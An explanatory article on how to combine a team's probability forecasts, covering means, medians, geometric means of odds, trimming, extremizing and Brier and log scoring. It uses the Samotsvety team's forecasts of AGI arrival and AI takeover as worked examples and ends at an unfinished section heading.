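# Combining the forecasts of small expert teams: trimming, averaging odds, and what the resulting AI timelines show

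## Why a team's forecasts have to be combined, and how forecasts are scored

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's probabilities for an event into one. Intelligence agencies, forecasting websites and small teams of practised forecasters each do this with some formula, called a pooling rule. Two reasonable rules can give noticeably different answers from the same forecasts.

In September 2022, Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, surveyed its members about AI. Eleven of them estimated the probability that misaligned AI (roughly, AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe struck before sufficiently capable systems existed. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Samotsvety published a combined forecast of 25%, which Lifland calculated by removing the highest and lowest forecasts and taking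 the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.

A philanthropist deciding how much to spend against such a takeover can do little with a range that wide, which is one reason to combine the forecasts into a single number. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual statistical reason: people who forecast independently make uncorrelated errors, so averaging their forecasts should roughly cancel those errors.

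The rule used to combine forecasts can affect accuracy a good deal. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), whose team won the contest they describe in *Forecasting Tournaments*, estimated that better statistical pooling improved accuracy by a further 35% over a plain average. They estimated gains of about 10% each from recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them interact. But they pooled forecasts from hundreds of volunteers on questions that mostly closed within months, and the result may not carry over to eleven people forecasting out to 2100.

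### Probability, odds and log-odds

An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |
| 90% | 9 (9 to 1) | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 (99 to 1) | 4.60 |

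On the log-odds scale, 50% is zero, and the scale extends without limit in both directions. The step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%, even though it covers nine percentage points rather than forty.

The main reason to use log-odds is that a given piece of evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the odds were beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose a forecaster learns something that is nine times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. That raises a forecast of 10% to 50%, 50% to 90%, or 90% to nearly 99%. All three changes are the same size in log-odds, although the last is much smaller in percentage points.

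Averaging log-odds and converting back is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For Samotsvety's lowest and highest forecasts alone, 3% and 91.5%, this gives 37%, while the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 47%.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they use. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts. Mellers and colleagues sorted theirs into narrow bands of stated probability and compared each band with the share of forecasts that proved right. Their volunteers were well calibrated except at the very top of the scale. When they said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

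A useful forecaster needs resolution as well as calibration. Resolution means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't. If a fifth of the events on a list will happen, a forecaster who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which ones will happen.

The Brier score rewards both. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.69.

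| Forecast | What happened | Brier score (0 to 1) | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | The event happened | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 70% | It did not | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 99% | The event happened | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 99% | It did not | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Both scores penalize the failed 99% forecast, but the log score penalizes it much more heavily, and the difference grows as forecasts approach 100%. If the failed forecast had been 99.9%, the Brier score would rise only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score would rise from 4.6 to 6.9. A failed forecast of 100% has an infinite log score. A comparison of pooling rules can therefore give different results under the two scores, particularly if one rule tends to produce extreme probabilities.

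Both are also "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that is not proper, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Exaggeration worsens the expected Brier and log scores, where lower is better. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of 0.61, but if they say 99%, they should expect 0.29 and 1.39.

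Scores depend on how hard the questions were, so researchers and websites usually compare forecasters with others who answered the same questions. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for instance, describes a leaderboard score that measures each person against the crowd. Performance on a single question is also very weak evidence of skill. In 2011 the tournament organisers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, a sensible base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, although the trained teams were clearly better across the whole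 tournament.

Samotsvety's 25% forecast of an AI takeover by 2100 cannot be scored until then unless the takeover happens sooner, and either way it will be scored on a single outcome. Any confidence in the forecast has to come from how the same people or the same formula did on other questions, or from theoretical arguments about the formula.

### Who the forecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched in 2011 to compete in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five academic teams took part. The whole effort lasted until 2015 and, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) in *Superforecasting*, involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions.

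After the first year, the project put its top 2%, sixty people, in five teams of twelve. These superforecasters stayed well ahead of ordinary teams in the second year, although some of the experts the project had informally consulted, who gave contradictory advice, had expected them to fall back towards the average. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues report an average second-year score of 0.25 for superforecasters' first-week forecasts, against 0.38 to 0.40 for members of ordinary teams (on the 0-to-2 scale). By the last week the figures were 0.07 and 0.16. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports some regression to the mean in the tournament as a whole, but about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which is far too many for luck to explain.

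It is harder to say why the superforecasters succeeded. They were talented, but they also had other superforecasters as teammates, had a flattering title, and worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question while members of regular teams made 1.6. Tetlock and colleagues list the question of how well the same people would have done without the label as an open problem. The evidence is also limited to fairly short-range forecasts. Questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, so superforecasters' records from that period only show how well they forecast some months ahead.

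The Good Judgment Project became a company, which still certifies superforecasters and runs a public site, Good Judgment Open. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, is open to anyone with an account. It reports more than 11,000 resolved questions, and its headline "community prediction" is a median that takes account of when people forecast. INFER, a third platform, started as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. It has since closed, and its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions.

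These sites publish leaderboards, which people use to recruit small expert teams of roughly three to fifteen forecasters, chosen for past accuracy, who usually talk before they forecast. This practice relies on the finding that forecasting skill lasts, for which *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) cites a growing body of research. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022) describes a paid programme that took most of its members from the previous season's accurate and active users, and sought 10 to 15 more with good records elsewhere. Metaculus says that each of its "Pro Forecasters" has at least 176 resolved questions and, by its estimate, has ranked in the top 0.1% of the site. It also assembles Pros into teams and pools their views. A high rank can also reflect how many questions a person has answered, because one Metaculus leaderboard adds up scores across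 all of them.

Samotsvety grew the same way. Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere began by forecasting as a team on Foretell, then invited others with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open. They found some members through personal connections, and Lifland acknowledges that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. He therefore computed a separate figure for the five respondents who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. On the takeover question, their figure was 14%, compared with 25% for the full group. The exact number is unreliable with only five people, but the choice of members can evidently change the result a lot before anyone picks a formula for combining the forecasts.

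### Why good forecasters disagree

Sometimes one forecaster knows things that another doesn't. Suppose two people both start at 10%. One then learns a fact that multiplies the odds by nine and arrives at 50%; the other learns a different fact that triples the odds and arrives at 25%. If the two facts are independent given whether the event happens, someone who knew both would multiply the odds by 27 and arrive at 75%. No average of 25% and 50% can be that high, but the two forecasters can reach 75% if they tell each other their facts. In the Good Judgment Project, team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and may only reflect that keen people both comment more and forecast better.

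People can also weigh the same information differently. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed the same long report on the danger, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, or watched a presentation of it, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI, so some knew things the others didn't, but those private facts probably don't explain most of the gap between 3% and 91.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a larger gap when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all of them experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 200. When forecasters share the same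 evidence, a formula has no missing facts to add up, and pooling just averages judgements that are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong.

Members may also disagree because they are answering different questions. One might count it as an AI takeover if people gradually hand over control without objecting, or if the AI does exactly what a small group of humans wanted, while another might not. Two members who agreed about what will happen could therefore give very different probabilities, and the average would not be the probability of any definite event. Small changes of wording do seem to matter. The same eleven people gave pooled forecasts of 81% for "transformative AI" by 2100 and 73% for "AGI" by 2100. The two terms were defined differently, and only the first question set aside earlier catastrophes. On the forecasting platforms, somebody eventually has to decide what a question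 meant, and INFER reserved that decision for its own staff. Nobody has yet had to decide what counts as an AI takeover. When members disagree because they interpret a question differently, the solution is to write a better question, since no pooling rule can fix the problem.

An outsider cannot tell how much of Samotsvety's spread came from each of these. Lifland published the range and the pooled figures without the individual forecasts, and he explained that the forecasters had no time to write out their reasons.

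## The pooling rules, applied to the same eight forecasts

Samotsvety met again on 21 January 2023 to update its AI timelines, and this time it published each person's forecasts. Eight forecasters gave probabilities that AGI would arrive by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. They defined its arrival as the point when a system could match well-informed humans in a Turing test whose judges tried hard to identify it. Their probabilities for 2030 were 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23%. With the individual forecasts, anyone can apply each pooling rule and see how far the results differ.

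### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean of probabilities is the ordinary average:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The eight forecasts add up to 244 percentage points, so their mean is 30.5%. The median is the middle forecast when they are sorted, or the average of the middle two when there is an even number of forecasts. The middle two here are 28% and 33%, so the median is also 30.5%.

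The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. Convert each forecast to odds, take the natural logarithm, average the logarithms to get L, and turn L back into a probability:

L = [ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))] / n

pooled probability = eᴸ / (1 + eᴸ)

| Forecast for 2030 | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| 23% | 0.299 | −1.21 |
| 26% | 0.351 | −1.05 |
| 28% | 0.389 | −0.94 |
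| 33% | 0.493 | −0.71 |
| 35% | 0.538 | −0.62 |
| 39% | 0.639 | −0.45 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.41 |

Before rounding, the log-odds average −0.846. That corresponds to odds of 0.429, or a probability of 0.429/1.429 = 30.0%. Multiplying the eight odds together and taking the eighth root gives the same odds without logarithms.

The trimmed version leaves out the 20% and the 40% and averages the log-odds of the other six forecasts. The result is −0.829, which corresponds to a probability of 30.4%. Samotsvety had used this method for its AI forecasts four months earlier, although the January 2023 figures are untrimmed.

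All four results lie within half a percentage point of each other. Over the range these forecasters used, log-odds rise nearly linearly with probability. Going from 20% to 21% adds 0.06 to the log-odds and going from 39% to 40% adds 0.04, so a percentage point counts roughly the same at both ends of the group. By comparison, going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70. Replacing the forecaster at 20% with a second one at 40% would have raised the mean by 2.5 points, about five times the gap between the highest and lowest of the four results.

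For 2050 the same people, in the same order, said 75%, 70%, 58%, 73%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 44%. The mean is 62.5%, the geometric mean of odds 63.0%, the trimmed version 63.8% and the median 65%. The median is highest because the two lowest forecasts, 44% and 50%, are well below the rest and lower the averages. The median would still be 65% if both had been 60%.

Each of these calculations treats all forecasters equally. If there is reason to trust one forecaster more than another, both kinds of average can instead use unequal weights that add up to 1 in place of the 1/n.

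### Why the geometric mean of probabilities needs rescaling

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives inconsistent results. For 2030, multiplying the eight forecasts and taking the eighth root gives 29.7%. But each forecaster also implied a probability that AGI would *not* arrive by 2030 (61%, 72% and so on), and the geometric mean of those eight numbers is 69.2%. The two results add up to about 99%, but they should add up to 100% because AGI either arrives by 2030 or doesn't.

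The shortfall is small here because the forecasters mostly agreed. Suppose instead that one person says 50% and another says 99%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 70% for "yes" and 7% for "no", which leaves 23% unaccounted for. The result also depends on the wording of the question, because asking whether the event will fail to happen gives 7%, which implies a 93% chance that it will happen rather than 70%.

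Dividing both numbers by their total fixes this. For Samotsvety's 2030 forecasts, 29.7% divided by 98.8% is 30.0%, the same as the geometric mean of odds. The two methods always agree. If G is the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities and H is the geometric mean of the "no" probabilities, rescaling gives G/(G + H), a probability with odds of G/H. G/H is the nth root of the product of the p's divided by the nth root of the product of the (1−p)'s, which is the geometric mean of the odds.

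The two rules give the same result if the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. Samotsvety's table lists them separately, and the gap between them grows as the forecasts rise, reaching 80% against 82% for AGI by 2100. The 80% is not rescaled. The same calculation would give 17% for "no AGI by 2100", so the two probabilities sum to only about 97%.

The rescaled rule also works for questions with more than two answers. In an example from Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The geometric means for the three outcomes are about 67%, 13% and 9%, which add up to 89%. After rescaling, they become 75%, 15% and 10%. The mean of probabilities needs no rescaling, because the averages already add up to 100%.

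### Extremizing

An extremized forecast starts from the same average log-odds L and multiplies it by a factor d greater than 1 before converting back:

pooled probability = e^(dL) / (1 + e^(dL))

People do this when they suspect the average is too cautious, for example because each forecaster holds a different part of the evidence. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a one-parameter formula of this kind from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a factor of 2 did well on that paper's data. Here are all the rules together, with factors above and below 2.

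| Rule | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 30.5% | 62.5% |
| Median | 30.5% | 65.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| The same, trimmed | 30.4% | 63.8% |
| Extremized by 1.5 | 22.0% | 69.0% |
| Extremized by 2 | 15.6% | 74.4% |
| Extremized by 2.5 | 10.8% | 79.1% |

Extremizing makes far more difference than the choice of average. It lowers the 2030 figure, which is below 50%, and raises the 2050 figure, which is above 50%. With a factor of 2.5, the pooled forecast is lower than all eight individual forecasts for 2030 and higher than all eight for 2050.

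Extremizing makes the forecasts much more confident about when AGI will arrive. The unextremized forecasts put 33% of the probability between 2030 and 2050. A factor of 1.5 raises that to 47%, and a factor of 2.5 to 68%. The date by which AGI is as likely as not doesn't change, because extremizing multiplies the log-odds, which are zero at that date. If the pooled log-odds rise steadily between 2030 and 2050, that date is about 2042 in every case. Without extremizing, the middle half of the probability, from the 25% date to the 75% date, starts before 2030 and ends after 2050. Under the same assumption, a factor of 2.5 narrows it to roughly 2036 to 2049.

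The problem is clearer in the forecasts for 2100, whose geometric mean of odds is 82%. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 raises this to 98%, but two of the eight forecasters gave AGI only an 80% to 90% chance of *ever* arriving, since some other catastrophe might come first. The formula doesn't account for that upper limit.

The factor can go higher still. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that with two forecasters, a factor of 1 gives the geometric mean of odds and a factor of 2 multiplies the two odds. Multiplying is correct if both people started from 50% and then saw independent evidence. With eight forecasters, it means a factor of 8, which changes Samotsvety's numbers to 0.1% for 2030 and 98.6% for 2050. These results aren't believable, because the eight had discussed the same report together and so their evidence wasn't independent.

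None of these rules moves Samotsvety's pooled forecasts across 50%. Tammet and colleagues give a similar example with forecasts of 30% and 80%, for which the mean is 55%, the geometric mean of odds 57% and the product of the odds 63%. A test that only counted how often a pooled forecast fell on the right side of 50% would find no difference between these rules, so it is better to compare them with the Brier or log score.

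Everything so far pushes forecasts away from 50%. An alternative is to push them away from a base rate, or prior, whose log-odds are L₀:

pooled log-odds = L₀ + d(L − L₀)

Changing the starting point can reverse the effect of extremizing. If the base rate for AGI by 2030 were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, extremizing would raise Samotsvety's 30% to 46% with a factor of 1.5 and to 77% with a factor of 2.5. Extremizing from 50% lowered it to 22% and 11%. AGI has no obvious base rate, as an event with a long history might, so anyone extremizing an AGI forecast has to choose a starting point as well as a factor, and either choice can affect the result more than the eight forecasts do. Samotsvety mentioned the idea of pooling deviations from a base rate in March 2022. Some members found it more elegant, but the group kept the plain geometric mean of odds, partly because the alternative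 had been tested less.

### Where the choice of average matters

Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider who knows the subject well gives it 0.1%. The mean of probabilities is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the insider had stronger information and forecast 0.01% instead, the mean of probabilities would hardly change, at 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.33%.

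The mean barely changes if the insider's forecast drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, because both are nearly zero next to the outsider's 10%. The same tenfold drop cuts the geometric mean of odds by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the insider can really tell such small probabilities apart.

The gap widens if the outsider is less sure. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools 0.1% with 50% and gets about 3% from the geometric mean of odds, compared with 25% from the arithmetic mean. The effect is mirrored near 100%, because both rules treat "yes" and "no" alike.

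Most sets of forecasts are less lopsided than this. In a simulation of 100,000 ten-person teams with normally distributed log-odds, the two averages mostly differed by 0 to 3 percentage points when most of the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, and by 0 to 18 points when they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

Percentage points can be misleading for rare events, though. A 5% risk is only four points higher than a 1% risk, but it is five times as large, so it is worth paying five times as much to remove. In March 2022, for example, Samotsvety estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month. A nuclear expert who reviewed the work estimated a risk about ten times as high. Samotsvety said that different assumptions about whether people could get out in time accounted for a factor of 3, and that the way the expert had pooled a set of earlier estimates accounted for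 a further factor of 1.5 to 3.

### A single forecast of 0% or 100%

Take the eight forecasts for 2030 again, and imagine that the person who said 20% had been much more sceptical.

| Lowest forecast | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Trimmed | Extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (actual) | 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 30.5% | 22.3% | 30.4% | 13.4% |
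| 0.1% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 17.7% | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| One in a million | 28.0% | 30.5% | 8.3% | 30.4% | 2.7% |
| 0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, whatever the other seven people forecast. If the forecaster at 40% had said 100% instead, the geometric mean of odds would have been 100%, and the mean 38%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the formula produces zero divided by zero. Tammet and colleagues note that software that returns 50% in that case is following its own convention rather than the pooling rule.

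A pooled forecast of exactly 0% risks an infinite log score, so anyone who uses the geometric mean of odds has to forbid forecasts of 0% and 100% or replace them with less extreme ones. The choice of replacement affects the pooled forecast. In this example, replacing 0% with one in a thousand gives 17.7%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 8.3%.

The mean can be calculated when some forecasts are zero, but a high forecast can dominate it when the others are low. If seven people say 0.1% and an eighth says 50%, the mean is 6.3% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.24%. If one person in eight is certain that something will happen, the mean is at least 12.5%, even if the other seven are certain that it won't.

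The median and the trimmed version stay the same in the table because only one forecast changed, and it was already the lowest. But trimming removes only one forecast from each end. If the second-lowest forecaster had also said 0%, one zero would have remained after trimming, and the trimmed result would also have been 0%.

Samotsvety's London estimate was a real example of this. The eight forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts (one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). Pooling all eight gave 3.1 micromorts, while removing the most extreme forecasts from both ends gave 24, nearly eight times as high. The highest forecast was only about five times the trimmed figure, but the lowest was 240,000 times smaller than it, so the lowest forecast affected the average of log-odds far more. Samotsvety published 24 as its main estimate because the outliers were so extreme.

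This affects larger teams less. If one forecaster cuts a very small probability to a tenth of its value, the pooled odds fall by about 25% in a team of eight and 68% in a team of two. Samotsvety updated its nuclear forecasts in October 2022 and corrected a pooling error a day after publication. It said that with so few estimates the results were fairly sensitive to each one, and that it was trying to bring in more forecasters.

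## Theoretical arguments for averaging odds and for averaging probabilities

If one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%, the mean of probabilities is 30% and the geometric mean of odds is 25%. A single outcome can't show which figure was better, so theorists have listed properties a sensible pooling rule should have and worked out which rules have them. These arguments apply equally to forecasts about next month and forecasts about 2100, provided the forecasters fit the assumptions.

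### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose both forecasters now learn a fact and agree that it multiplies the odds by nine. The 10% forecast becomes 50%, and the 50% forecast becomes 90%. The group can pool these new forecasts, or it can multiply the odds of its old pooled forecast by nine.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% becomes 75% | 50% and 90% give 75% |
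| Mean of probabilities | 30% becomes 79% | 50% and 90% give 70% |

The order doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds, because the fact adds ln 9 to everyone's log-odds and therefore to their average. But the order changes the mean of probabilities by nine percentage points.

A rule is externally Bayesian if combining the forecasts and then updating on new evidence always gives the same result as updating first. The idea comes from *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 RAND memorandum in which Albert Madansky proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. The property is useful because a reader who knows only a team's published figure can update it on later news and get the same answer as the team would by asking its members again. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* points out that a group without the property is also open to a "Dutch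 book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The mean of probabilities lacks the property, and Dietrich thinks this rules it out for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating.

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions only one family of formulas has the property. In his setting, each member of the group has a probability density f for some unknown quantity, and they share a common likelihood, which means they agree on how probable the data would be for each value of that quantity. The pooled density must then be proportional to

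f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × … × fₙ^wₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this is the geometric mean of odds. The weights have to add up to 1 because otherwise the group would count the shared evidence more or less than once. Multiplying the two forecasters' odds, for instance, would count the factor of nine twice, and extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would count it one and a half times.

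On a single yes-or-no question, though, other rules are also externally Bayesian. Shared evidence moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount, so the forecasts stay in the same order and the middle one moves by that amount too. The median is therefore externally Bayesian when the number of forecasters is odd. Samotsvety's trimmed rule is too, because trimming removes the same people before and after the update. External Bayesianity is an argument against the mean of probabilities, but not for preferring the plain geometric mean of odds to the trimmed one.

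The property also applies only to evidence that everyone learns. If only the first forecaster had learned the fact, both forecasts would have been 50%, and the geometric mean of odds would have raised the group's forecast from 25% to 50%. That triples the group's odds, although the first forecaster's evidence justifies multiplying them by nine. Dietrich sees no principled Bayesian reason to exempt private evidence from the property. But the group can only give private evidence full weight by multiplying the members' odds, which double-counts whatever they both know.

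Geometric pooling can recover private evidence if people report enough detail. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two tosses of a coin, where both people start by giving probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 to the sequences HH, HT, TH and TT. One sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. Together, their evidence shows that the sequence was HT. Geometric pooling gives HT 100%, because it is the only sequence that neither person has ruled out. Averaging their probabilities gives 1/3 each to HH, HT and TT, even though one person has ruled out HH and the other has ruled out TT.

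Pettigrew and Weisberg don't think this settles much. A rule that uses the harmonic mean also gives the right answer, and so does a crude rule based only on which sequences the other person has ruled out. Besides, someone who reports a probability for every sequence has in effect told you what they saw, and asking them directly would be easier.

### Keeping related probabilities consistent

The mean of probabilities has a property called marginalization: pooling a set of probabilities and then adding some of them up gives the same answer as adding them up first and then pooling. The geometric mean of odds lacks this property. The two weather experts from the previous section gave sun 60% and 75%, and pooling their forecasts for sun, cloud and rain geometrically gave sun 75%. If they had forecast only whether it would be sunny, their odds would have been 1.5 and 3, and the pooled probability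 68%. The mean of their probabilities for sun is 67.5% in both cases.

Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds* has a more symmetrical example. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Nothing distinguishes the three outcomes, so each should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only about 97%. It also gives "A or B" 67.5%, although its separate probabilities for A and B add up to 65%.

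One commenter suggested rescaling the three figures to add up to 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. Asking about them could only raise it, whatever the experts believed, so the increase couldn't reflect new evidence. The weather forecast rose in the same way, from 68% to 75%.

For questions with more than two outcomes, no useful rule is externally Bayesian and also calculates each event's pooled probability from the forecasts for that event alone. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites an older result that the mean of probabilities, possibly weighted, is the only rule that pools each event separately in this way and keeps a unanimous forecast unchanged. The mean isn't externally Bayesian unless one person gets all the weight.

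For AI timelines the inconsistency is fairly small. Pooling the eight Samotsvety forecasters' odds of AGI by 2030 and by 2050, then subtracting the resulting probabilities, gives a 33.0% chance of AGI between those years. Pooling their implied odds for that period directly gives 31.6%. Averaging their probabilities gives 32.0% either way.

Whether people pool their forecasts or the beliefs behind them can matter more than which average they use. Suppose two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees 9 heads in 98 tosses and forecasts a 10% chance of heads on the next toss. The other sees 49 heads in a different 98 tosses and forecasts 50%. Someone who had seen all 196 tosses would forecast 29.8%, so the mean of the probabilities, 30%, is almost exactly right, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 25%, which is too low. The two people could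 instead geometrically pool their whole distributions over the coin's bias. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this is equivalent to updating on the average of the two samples, here 29 heads in 98 tosses, which gives the same 30% forecast as averaging the probabilities. Forecasters who each estimate a base rate from a different set of historical cases are in roughly this position, so the mean of their probabilities is a good choice.

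### Mennen's dispute with Sevilla

Mennen argued against a common recommendation to average log-odds by default. The researcher Jaime Sevilla had recommended this, and the two debated it at length.

Mennen's deepest objection was that external Bayesianity is undesirable when a rule gives every forecaster equal weight. New evidence bears on the forecasters as well as the event, because some of them expected it more than others. Suppose the fact in the earlier example had a 90% chance of turning up if the event was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 10% would have expected it with probability 18%, and the forecaster at 50% with probability 50%. If you initially thought each was equally likely to have the right model, your weights on them should now be 26% and 74%. Applying those weights to their updated forecasts of 50% and 90% gives a mean of 79%, the same as pooling first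 and then updating. The mean seemed to fail only because the weights stayed at 50% each. The geometric mean of odds stops being externally Bayesian once the weights change, and gives 83% instead of the 75% you get by pooling first.

Sevilla agreed that evidence about the experts should change their weights, but doubted that pooling brings in any such evidence. Mennen replied that the evidence comes from the news, not from the pooling, because two people who forecast different probabilities for an event will usually also have expected related news to different degrees. Mennen has the stronger argument, and external Bayesianity supports equal-weight averaging of odds less than it first appears to. The correction to the weights is large here because the evidence is strong and the forecasts are far apart. If the forecasts had been 28% and 33%, the weights would barely have changed.

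Sevilla and Mennen also disagreed about extreme forecasts. Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds relied partly on the example in which an insider says 0.1% and an outsider says 10%. If the insider goes down to 0.01%, the average of the two probabilities barely changes. Mennen objected that anyone who knows which one is the insider should give that person more weight. Giving the insider 90% of the weight lowers the average from 5.05% to a more reasonable 1.09%, but the insider's move to 0.01% still only lowers it to 1.01%.

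The more extreme forecast does not always come from the person who knows more. Mennen imagines two experts forecasting the exact results of 20 coin flips. The first gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second gives one sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's forecast for that sequence is far more extreme, but the second expert is the one who claims to know something about the coin.

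Commenters on the post gave two cases in which the forecasts are the same but the right answers are opposite. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, and anyone who believed it would waste a lot of money on tickets. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine say one in 100 million, based on the length of the sequence. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the tenth person is right, and the mean is at least within a factor of ten of their answer.

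Mennen claimed in a post that averaging log-odds is never correct, and another commenter tested this claim by simulation. In the simulation, a probability drifts over time as evidence comes in, and each expert sees its value at a random moment without knowing how late that moment is. Experts who look later tend to see more extreme values, so extreme forecasts deserve more weight on average. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. Mennen first objected that these experts were overconfident, then accepted that they weren't. Forecasters who all follow the same news, some more closely than others, resemble this model fairly well.

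Mennen also argues that the expected harm from a disaster is proportional to its probability, not to its log-odds. Suppose one expert says 3% and another says 0.01%. If the second expert lowers their forecast to one in a billion, the mean stays at about 1.5% while the geometric mean of odds falls from 0.18% to 0.0006%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the disaster should mostly care whether the expert who said 3% is right, and the second expert's lower forecast has little bearing on that. This argument is convincing if one of the two experts is right and the other has nothing to add, but less so if the second expert has strong evidence that the first hasn't seen.

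Finally, Mennen suspected that averaging log-odds scores well on real questions only because forecasters tend to be underconfident. It usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, and making an underconfident group's forecast more extreme tends to help. With two forecasts, the result is always at least as extreme. With more, it can be less extreme: forecasts of 1%, 80%, 80% and 80% have a mean of 60% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 47%. Sevilla replied that this was an empirical matter, and that averaging log-odds kept a small lead on the log score even after he had extremized both averages by the factor that worked best for each, though he had chosen the factors using the same questions. Mennen later retracted the description of averaging log-odds as "senseless" because it seemed to perform well.

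### Matching the average to the scoring rule

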